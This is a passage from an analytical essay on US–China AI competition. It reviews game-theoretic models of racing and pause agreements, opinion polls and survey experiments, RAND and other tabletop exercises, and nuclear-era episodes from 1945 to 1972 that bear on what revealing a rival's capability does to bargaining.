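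In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It decides to build anyway because it sees a 20% chance that, if it abstains, China will build one with results that are just as bad for the United States. If a trusted assessment showed that China was much further behind and lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

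A high score for a Chinese model would not show that China was racing, however, because a state can make excellent coding assistants without a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be detectable because satellites can see its enormous data centres, though they concede that detection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites. In their model, a government would probably learn more about q from counting data centres than from a benchmark.

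### Showing restraint as well as strength

In the signalling game in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the leader must instead convince its rival that it would not exploit a decisive advantage. The leader first sends a signal, such as a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war that would hurt them both. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation would be worse for the rival than the war.

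A promise can keep the peace only if an aggressive leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by exploiting its advantage. The rival learns nothing if the leader instead spends money up front that it can't recover, though such costly signals can prove strength in other models. An aggressive leader wants to avoid the preventive war even more than a restrained one does, so it will spend any amount that a restrained leader would.

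A restrained leader can also turn aggressive, and a new government might be enough to cause this. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from the war and 100 from being exploited. It will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the leader will turn aggressive before gaining its advantage.

The game treats the leader's future strength as certain, but according to the paper, real adversaries would be unsure of it, which makes them easier to reassure. A test result could remove that uncertainty. Suppose the costs are the same as before and the rival sees a 15% chance that the leader would exploit a decisive advantage. If the rival thinks the leader has a 50% chance of gaining that advantage, its expected loss from waiting is 7.5, so it waits. If an impressive test result raises the rival's estimate from 50% to 90%, the expected loss becomes 13.5 and the rival prefers war, although the leader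 is no more aggressive than before. A leader that advertises its strength may therefore also have to do more to show restraint.

### How long a pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rivals could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. In the paper's scenario, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which initially provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

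In a simplified model with constant research speed, the follower catches up ln(1 + u)/δ months after the leader stops. δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If δ is about 13% and u is 3.9, a follower six months behind catches up in about 12 months.

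During the pause, both countries freeze their AI capabilities but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it catches up. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated a year in, and 5.7 months after two years. The time the leader has to react, which Gan calls the response window, therefore shrinks even though the capability gap stays the same.

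Inspectors can deter cheating, but they cost money. Before paying for inspections, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. Each gets 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and inspectors don't catch it in time, it gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6. If they do catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Inspectors make an average of m findings a month, and each country pays 27 times m for the inspections.

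Cheating is unattractive only if m times the response window is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is what a successful cheat gains over racing and 1.5 is what an honest country gains. But neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which is called the critical window.

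One row of Gan's results shows the agreement shortly before it fails:

| Month of pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of agreement after monitoring costs | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 | Yes |

The catch-up time is still 7.10 months, just above the critical length of 6.89. Deterrence therefore requires 0.383 / 7.10 = 0.0539 findings a month. Inspections that produce findings at this rate cost each country 1.456, which reduces the agreement's value from 2.5 to 1.044. Racing is worth slightly less, at 1.0, so both countries stay in. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and by month 24 the agreement is worth only 0.699. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but neither country would pay for them.

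Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Monitoring needs only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to deter cheating. A government that could not accept a 68% chance of failing to catch a cheat in time would have to pay for more monitoring.

#### Near-equals

Rivals that are more alike need more monitoring, because each has less time to react. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much, so the agreement never starts. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months the follower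 needs to catch up.

If the two countries have equal capability, whichever cheats is immediately ahead. Monitoring can help only if the cheating country must build a substantial lead before it can do any harm. If building that lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, the agreement never begins.

These dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and says that no evidence guides two of the main values behind them. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the baseline case, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. When Gan replaces the mild risks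 assumed in the payoffs with the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower.

### Whether a large or a small gap favours agreement

In Gan's model, a wide gap helps by giving the leader more time to catch a cheat, but it may also make the agreement end sooner. If the leader expects to end up with 55% of the control in an open race, instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The agreement then ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader expects 60%. A leader with a longer head start would probably expect a larger share, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Gan reports them separately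 and does not work out which is stronger.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees to stay away from one kind of technology. If being first is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. A plausible reason is that a leader far in front has little to fear and so little reason to share, while a laggard close behind would rather try to win.

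The gap can also hold back the laggard without an agreement. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A result showing that it had caught up would be bad news in this model, as in the 2013 model.

A close race may, however, make preventive war less likely. Katzke and Futerman think a state might not attack a rival's superintelligence project if it believed it could win the race itself. But the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. If the gap is wide, the leader has time to be careful, but the laggard has a reason to attack.

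*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues, without a formal model, that the gap may affect the terms of a deal as well as the chances of reaching one. The paper discusses when states should raise an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI. With a larger gap, a leader mainly worried about AI risk can insist that the limit stay until the danger has fallen, even if this is harder to verify than a fixed date and has less precedent in other treaties. The paper also recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The signatories would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

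The models give little support to the idea that a bigger lead always makes agreement easier. A wider gap generally helps with monitoring and leaves more room for safety, but it can also mean the follower has too little to gain from signing. None of the models shows whether the gap of about seven months between the United States and China is too large or too small.

### What a test result could settle

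Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that governments will have opinions about but can't check by testing a rival's model. One is about whether a small lead is decisive, as it is in the 2013 model. Another is about how bad it would be to lose. Armstrong and colleagues represent this as enmity, and for Katzke and Futerman it determines whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoners' dilemma.

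A test can estimate the current gap, and repeated tests can show whether it is growing. Testers can also examine a rival's precautions directly, as British and American testers did when they found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop a simulated attack. The 2013 model includes no such tests, so each team infers how careful its rival will be from what it knows about capability and enmity. Evidence that a strong rival was also careful might therefore calm the race, even if the rival's capability score alone would intensify it.

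The gap in months does not determine how long a follower would need to catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind might need 12 months to catch a paused leader, 6.0 if it relied entirely on its own research, or 4.4 if it also had the leader's computing power. The follower would get the same score on the day of the test in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, a government would need to know how many chips the follower has and how much it learns from the leader, which is one reason evidence about distillation could matter in negotiations. During a pause, tests of the two countries' declared models would show an unchanged gap for two years while the time left to respond fell by half.

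## What experiments and simulation games show about reactions to a rival's strength

The models of bargaining and racing make assumptions about how governments react to a rival's strength, and an experiment could check them. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, tell one that a test had put China's best AI model nine months behind America's and the other that the two were level, and ask both what their government should demand or offer. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups' answers would be an effect of the result they heard.

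No published experiment appears to have tested how officials or the public react to evaluation results about a rival's AI capabilities. Researchers have tested arguments about an AI race and reactions to other kinds of signals, pollsters have asked people who is ahead, and experts have acted out crises in simulation games.

### An experiment on arguments about a race

The closest experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by a research group on AI policy. GovAI surveyed 2,000 Americans, all of whom read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else. The others also got a short news article with one of three messages:

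- the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China (with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official);
- the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war (with a quotation from Elon Musk);
- the race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all (with a quotation from Stephen Hawking).

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

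On average, people weakly agreed with both policies. The Musk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but otherwise the messages had little effect. The appeal to stay ahead of China, which most resembles news of a strong rival, did not clearly change support for either policy.

This is only weak evidence that such news doesn't matter. The control group had also read about a race, so the appeal may have added little. The groups were also fairly small, at about 500 people each. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, researchers comparing groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points but would usually miss a difference of five. GovAI called the survey's results "more suggestive than conclusive".

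Most respondents did not treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so someone's view on military AI was almost no help in predicting their view on cooperation. If the same is true today, a test result could increase public support for military spending without reducing support for an agreement. People who had read the Musk article were more likely to see a conflict between the two policies.

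GovAI also warned that exaggerating China's AI capability could worsen tensions, and called for research on how accurate information about both countries affects opinion.

### Who the public thinks is ahead

The effect of accurate information depends partly on what people already believe. GovAI asked each respondent to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about American research, 46% answered "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 52% of those asked about Chinese research.

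In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults which country was more advanced in AI. According to Seth and Quaggin in the South China Morning Post, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were level and 33% were unsure. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

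Epoch AI and CAISI both put China months behind, which conflicts with public opinion. People may be judging something other than the best model's score, such as prices, robots or the apps on their phones. DeepSeek's chat app was the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. Still, an accurate test result would make China look weaker than many Americans had supposed. An experiment that told people only that China was catching up would measure their reaction to a different kind of news.

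America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible. It asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, and 33% said yes. The group calls this a 14% increase, which probably means 14 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the threat without a comparison group that answered twice and heard nothing about China in between. Some people may have changed their answer because the pollster had hinted at a better one.

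Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that presented a trade-off instead of a threat. A majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant losing the lead to China. The firm found much the same in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. The two pollsters' results are compatible, since a question about a Chinese threat makes people think about speed, while one about safety rules makes them think about accidents. The public's reaction to a real test result would probably depend a good deal on whether politicians and newspapers presented it as a sign of a Chinese threat or of a safety risk.

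A government seeking domestic support for an agreement would also face public doubt that the rival would comply, which capability scores cannot resolve. In the campaign group's poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development.

#### Opinion in China

There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion. The Jamestown Foundation, which published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, noted that public data on what people in China think about AI are rare. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Its scenarios varied how lethal a military AI system was and how much control humans kept over it, but not how strong the rival was.

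*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares support for national and international AI rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. So international rules seem to have some of their weakest public support in the two countries that would have to make the largest concessions. These are standing preferences, but news about a rival might change them in either direction.

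### When people discount a signal

People may also interpret the same evidence differently. In *The Price of Peace*, the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun used two survey experiments to study how Americans read costly signals in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The signals pushed opinions further apart because the people who changed their minds most were those who had needed the least reassurance to begin with.

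Those signals were about intentions, while an AI test measures strength, and a score may be harder to explain away than a diplomatic gesture. But opinions about China's progress in AI may also depend more on views of China than on views of AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by RAND, an American research organisation. In it, 38% rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 10, the maximum. People who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of China as a competitor. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the same people's views would change if they learned more.

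Laboratory bargaining games can separate the effect of strength from that of these prior views. An experimenter has two students divide a sum of money, secretly gives one of them better odds if they fail to agree, and observes what happens when the other finds out. Because the experimenter sets the odds, researchers can compare the students' choices with the best choices under Fearon's theory. However, the students risk only a few dollars and don't answer to voters or generals.

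A more specific weakness of these games is that players usually believe the odds because the experimenter announces them. A government reading a rival developer's technical report has no neutral party to confirm the results. To reproduce that situation, a game would have to let the stronger player announce a score and leave the other player to guess whether it was true.

### Experts told of a Chinese crash programme

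RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to real policymaking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Participants act as senior American officials in a crisis and recommend a response to the president. In the RAND team's newsletter, Girven counted 52 sessions in a year across nine scenarios. Each took two hours and had about 13 players, judging by the total of more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

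The scenario most relevant to a rival's strength is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

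From the first piece of news, players learn what China intends and can infer how soon China thinks it can succeed. The second comes from a company that wants something from the government. Neither is a test result that players can rely on. Players recognised that they had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad.

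Although nobody had verified the claim, participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American companies. They also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or accelerating America's. Those who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some American advantage for an entente, or general understanding, with China. Both groups had heard the same news, so their disagreement came largely from their existing views on the dangers of AI, much as in the Iran experiments.

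They also differed over how much it mattered to be first. Participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, which they thought there was no time for. Armstrong and colleagues assume that even a tiny lead is decisive, but the RAND players treated this as an open question and wanted the government to be able to answer it quickly.

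Six sessions are too few to estimate how common each reaction would be in a real government. Since every session began with the same Chinese programme, they also can't show what participants would have recommended without it. The exercise is more useful for identifying questions officials might ask and disagreements they might have. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness rather than prediction.

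### Games without a rival at the table

Most of RAND's published scenarios are about shared dangers. Two *Infinite Potential* reports describe four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and ten runs of one in which an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The ten pandemic sessions involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, who know far more than students about what a government can do. But of the 20 sessions in the three reports, only the six runs of Two Moonshots began with news of a rival's AI programme.

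Even in those six, participants advised only the American side. They could recommend approaching Beijing, but no Chinese team was there to refuse, ask for something in return or make claims about its own models. The exercises therefore offer some evidence about confidence and willingness to talk, but very little about what terms either side would concede.

In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop game, players simulate a race between the United States and China and between developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators, who ran 43 games over four years, reported that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These results don't isolate the effect of learning how strong the other side was, because players' knowledge changed along with everything else in the game.

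*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in July 2026. Members of Congress played the American side of a cyber crisis, and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent first disrupted the contractors that the US military depends on for transport and supplies. When the Americans continued to defend a wide range of systems, it attacked undefended logistics software and corrupted the data used for decisions. The exercise was not a negotiation, and the players learned about their rival's strength from its attacks.

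An AI opponent could still be useful for studying negotiations, because it can play the same role hundreds of times while researchers change only what the human players know about it. Its behaviour would be poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, but the experiment would measure how the American players reacted.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments in a simulated crisis relied on whatever information the developer chose to share. The participants needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help. A government in that position would have little time to commission its own test before deciding what to ask of other countries.

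### A disagreement that a game could test

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on where the danger in an AI race comes from. Sarah Kreps argues that it comes mainly from a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a state might attack because it feared that a rival was close to being able to disarm it, even if no AI could make a disarming attack work.

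A modified version of Two Moonshots could test part of Kreps's argument. Half the groups, chosen at random, would hear only that China had started a crash programme. The other half would also get an assessment from testers they trusted, which might put the programme on schedule in some sessions and two years behind in others. If uncertainty is the main problem, groups with an assessment should recommend fewer drastic measures, even when it puts China on schedule. If they did so only when it put China behind, the rival's strength would matter more than the uncertainty. Players in the same session influence one another, so each session would count as roughly one observation, and the test would need many more than six sessions.

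## Historical cases in which a real advantage was revealed

Unlike players in RAND's exercises, Truman, Kennedy and Nixon faced rivals who could refuse. Nuclear history, which AI analysts often draw on, is documented in diaries, minutes and cables that show some of what each side knew and gave up. Three episodes are useful: the first atomic bomb in 1945, the American discovery in 1961 that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles, and the rough parity that preceded the first limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972. In each, it helps to separate what governments learned, who believed it, how they behaved afterwards and what either side conceded.

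### The atomic bomb, 1945–46

American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, when President Truman was at Potsdam, near Berlin, about to meet Stalin and Churchill to settle the future of Europe. Five days later he received a full account of the test, which Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had written for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. In *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*, Groves (1945) estimated the energy released at the equivalent of at least 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Half a mile from the explosion, the blast had torn a 70-foot steel tower from its concrete foundations and left it flat on the ground, and Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter.

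Stimson read the whole report aloud to Truman and to James Byrnes, the Secretary of State. He wrote in his diary that Truman was "tremendously pepped up" by it and spoke of an entirely new feeling of confidence. Churchill had noticed a change before he knew the cause. When he read the report the next day, he told Stimson that Truman had been "a changed man" at the last session, had told the Russians which demands they could not have, and had generally bossed the meeting. This is unusually good evidence of a change in manner, although the State Department's *Editor’s Note* on the conversation found no official record and relies on Stimson's diary. Churchill may also have remembered the session as more dramatic than it was once he could explain the change.

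The bomb also improved America's outside option. The United States had wanted Soviet help against Japan, but on 24 July Stimson told Truman that General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, seemed to feel the country no longer needed the Russians (Stimson, 1945, *Stimson diary*).

That afternoon Truman walked round the conference table and told Stalin about a powerful new weapon. The State Department's *Editor's Note* on this exchange relies only on memoirs, which differ slightly. Truman remembered that Stalin showed no special interest. Admiral Leahy reported Truman's impression that Stalin had not understood him, while Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, so Stalin probably understood more than Truman realised. Truman does not call the weapon atomic or describe the test in any of these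 accounts. His remark revealed very little about the American capability, which the bombing of Hiroshima demonstrated two weeks later.

In the bargain that ended the Potsdam conference, Stalin gave up his demand for a fixed sum in reparations and agreed to take most of them from the Soviet zone of Germany, and the Western leaders let Poland administer a large part of eastern Germany. American officials had been resisting a fixed sum before the atomic test, and Stalin got something for giving it up, so his concession may not have been a response to Truman's greater confidence after the test.

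#### The London deadlock

Byrnes expected the bomb to give him more leverage at the next meeting, when the foreign ministers met in London in September. According to *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, Stimson observed that Byrnes went there with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". Byrnes wanted broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria before he would discuss peace treaties with them. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, wanted those treaties, a trusteeship over part of Libya and a share in controlling Japan. At one tense moment, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket.

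Stalin was on holiday by the Black Sea and ran his side of the conference by cable, so a record of his instructions survives. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes them at length. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and a day later not to be afraid if the conference ended without major decisions. On 27 September he predicted that the Americans might offer something in order to get serious concessions in return, demanded "complete adamancy", and pointed out that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. Molotov was more willing to deal, and suggested settling if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan. They gave way on neither, and the conference ended without a communiqué.

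Nobody in London seems to have doubted that the bomb worked. Pechatnov thinks Stalin became especially tough because he saw this as the best way to devalue the bomb. That is Pechatnov's interpretation, and the instructions he quotes are about Romania, Libya, Japan and procedure. The historian David Holloway similarly thinks Stalin feared that any concession would show that atomic pressure worked and so invite more of it.

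The deadlock also has a simpler explanation. In terms of the earlier example, the bomb had greatly raised p, America's chance of winning a war with the Soviet Union, but neither side expected to fight that war. Byrnes was not threatening war over Romania, and the Red Army was already there, so Stalin would keep roughly what he had if the talks failed.

#### From Stimson's offer to the Baruch Plan

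Having the advantage also made Americans less willing to trade it away. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) proposed approaching Moscow directly about controlling the bomb, and suggested that the United States might stop all work on weapons if the Soviets did the same. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". The cabinet was unenthusiastic, and in polls that month about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets. Byrnes came home from London disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but no keener on Stimson's proposal. In October he argued that the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy to discuss international cooperation (State Department, 1945).

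When Byrnes did negotiate, in Moscow that December, he gave way on an important point. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) record that he accepted a Soviet request for the new United Nations commission on atomic energy to report to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented the American plan to that commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland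 abstained, and without Soviet support the plan was not adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its programme while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Either side could reject the other's plan while fully accepting how powerful the bomb was.

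#### What historians dispute

Gar Alperovitz argued in the 1960s that Truman put off a confrontation with Stalin until the bomb was ready, and that the wish to impress Moscow was part of why he used it on Japan. Gill's *Cold War Origins* discusses a similar thesis, that the United States became firmer and the Soviet Union became more willing to yield, but that this willingness had ended by the London conference. The best example of Soviet yielding is probably Bulgaria, where the authorities postponed an election in late August 1945. But Britain and the United States had also protested about the election and were withholding recognition from the government, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed.

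Barton Bernstein agreed with Alperovitz that American leaders hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. But he regarded this as a bonus, and thought the wish to end the war quickly was reason enough to use it. Most of this dispute is about American motives, and the accounts differ less on the Soviet response. Even in the account most favourable to atomic diplomacy, the Soviets yielded only for weeks, and Holloway doubts that they yielded much at all.

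### The end of the missile gap, 1961

In 1961 the United States discovered that it already had an advantage. Since the late 1950s many Americans, encouraged by Soviet boasts, had believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list different agencies' forecasts from the year before. On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), from which the Air Force dissented.

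| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | For mid-1961, made in 1960 | For 1961, made in September 1961 | For mid-1963, made in 1960 | For mid-1963, made in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | about 50 | 700 | about 250 |

Gresham credits CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, and other intelligence sources with making such estimates credible. Censors have blacked out most references to sources in the September estimate, but readers can still follow its reasoning. Analysts had learned from the Soviet test ranges what a missile site looked like, and could then search for the same layout elsewhere. Many suspected sites turned out to contain no ICBMs. The analysts had not seen everything, so the upper figure of 25 allowed for a few sites they might have missed.

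Everyone cut their figures, but the Air Force's were the highest in both 1960 and 1961. The Air Force also wanted more missiles of its own. Roswell Gilpatric, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minuteman ICBMs and that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, recommended 1,000. In another interview, held by WGBH, he said officials had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. However, the CIA notes show that the agency was still reviewing the evidence in May, so he may have remembered the discovery as tidier than it was.

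#### Gilpatric's speech

The Kennedy administration decided to tell the Soviets what it knew. On 21 October, Gilpatric gave a speech to businessmen at Hot Springs, Virginia. Kennedy had read it in advance, and the State Department had approved it. Time's *Our Real Strength* included long excerpts. Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. He claimed that, even after a surprise attack, it could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first.

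These excerpts contain no figure for Soviet missiles and do not mention satellites. But according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*, Gilpatric also remarked that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. He was telling Moscow that Washington knew its secret without revealing how, which is the kind of partial disclosure Holmes describes.

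Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had, and the Soviets may have had another reason to believe the speech. A letter from a Columbia University address, now in the National Library of Medicine, describes detailed briefings that reinforced the speech for NATO governments, some of which the Americans knew Soviet agents had penetrated. The writer seems to have been in a position to know. The Soviets would have found a spy's report of what Washington was telling its allies in private much harder to dismiss as a bluff than a public speech.

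#### Berlin

The speech came during a crisis over Berlin. In June Khrushchev had threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have given East Germany control over Western access to West Berlin. He dropped the deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused that decision. Khrushchev might have been responding to his own knowledge of Soviet weakness, to diplomatic contacts that autumn, or to Kennedy's measures since the summer, which included calling up some 150,000 reservists.

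The speech also did not make Soviet behaviour visibly milder. On 27 October Soviet and American tanks faced each other at a crossing point in Berlin, and both sides withdrew them the next day. The Western powers kept their access, and the wall that East Germany had begun in August stayed up. Khrushchev might have renewed his deadline sooner if he had still thought Washington believed in the missile gap, but none of his concessions can be dated to the speech.

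The clearest effect Gilpatric described was on America's allies. Washington wanted them to expand their conventional forces so that NATO could respond to a small attack without nuclear weapons, and persuading them was one of the speech's two purposes. He went to Europe straight afterwards and found that the speech made his negotiations with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. This is one man's recollection of his own speech after 25 years. Still, allies seem a more promising audience for such a disclosure than a rival, because they wanted it to be true.

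#### Whether the speech led to Cuba

Some historians have argued that exposing Soviet weakness encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The September estimate shows why this is plausible. The Soviets had very few ICBMs and would probably not have many more until a new model was ready in late 1962. They also had an estimated 250–300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. From Cuba, the longer-range missiles could reach Washington, so moving some there was a quick way to threaten the United States without waiting for more ICBMs.

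Khrushchev already knew about the weakness. The October 1961 speech showed him that the Americans knew too and were prepared to say so in public. If the speech mattered, it was because it ended a bluff that had given him some of the leverage of real missiles. Khrushchev also had other reasons to act. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and had placed its own medium-range missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs he gave the defence of Cuba as his main aim and the balance of power as a further one. He decided to send missiles to Cuba in the spring of 1962, at least five months after the speech, when all of these reasons were present.

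If the satellites had found the same thing and Washington had kept quiet, Khrushchev would still have been short of ICBMs and would still have wanted to protect Cuba, so he might well have sent the missiles anyway. Gilpatric did not think the missiles changed the strategic balance much. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called them an important tactical step that would complicate American policy on NATO and Berlin. Gilpatric's speech probably made the deployment somewhat more attractive, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main cause. The evidence does suggest that a rival whose weakness is exposed may look for a fast and dangerous remedy.

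### SALT I and parity

The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and built ICBMs at home instead. A CIA document on The Black Vault, a website that reposts declassified files, estimates that the Soviets had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers on 1 October 1972, compared with 10–25 eleven years earlier, as well as 516 launchers on submarines. American analysts had at first overestimated the Soviet force when it was weak, but CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that American estimates in the 1960s missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

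Soviet parity with the United States became apparent over several years, without an announcement, as analysts counted launchers in satellite images and the American total stopped at 1,054. Both governments accepted the counts, at least for launchers. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet delegation was content to let the Americans supply figures for both sides. American delegates later said a Soviet general had asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them.

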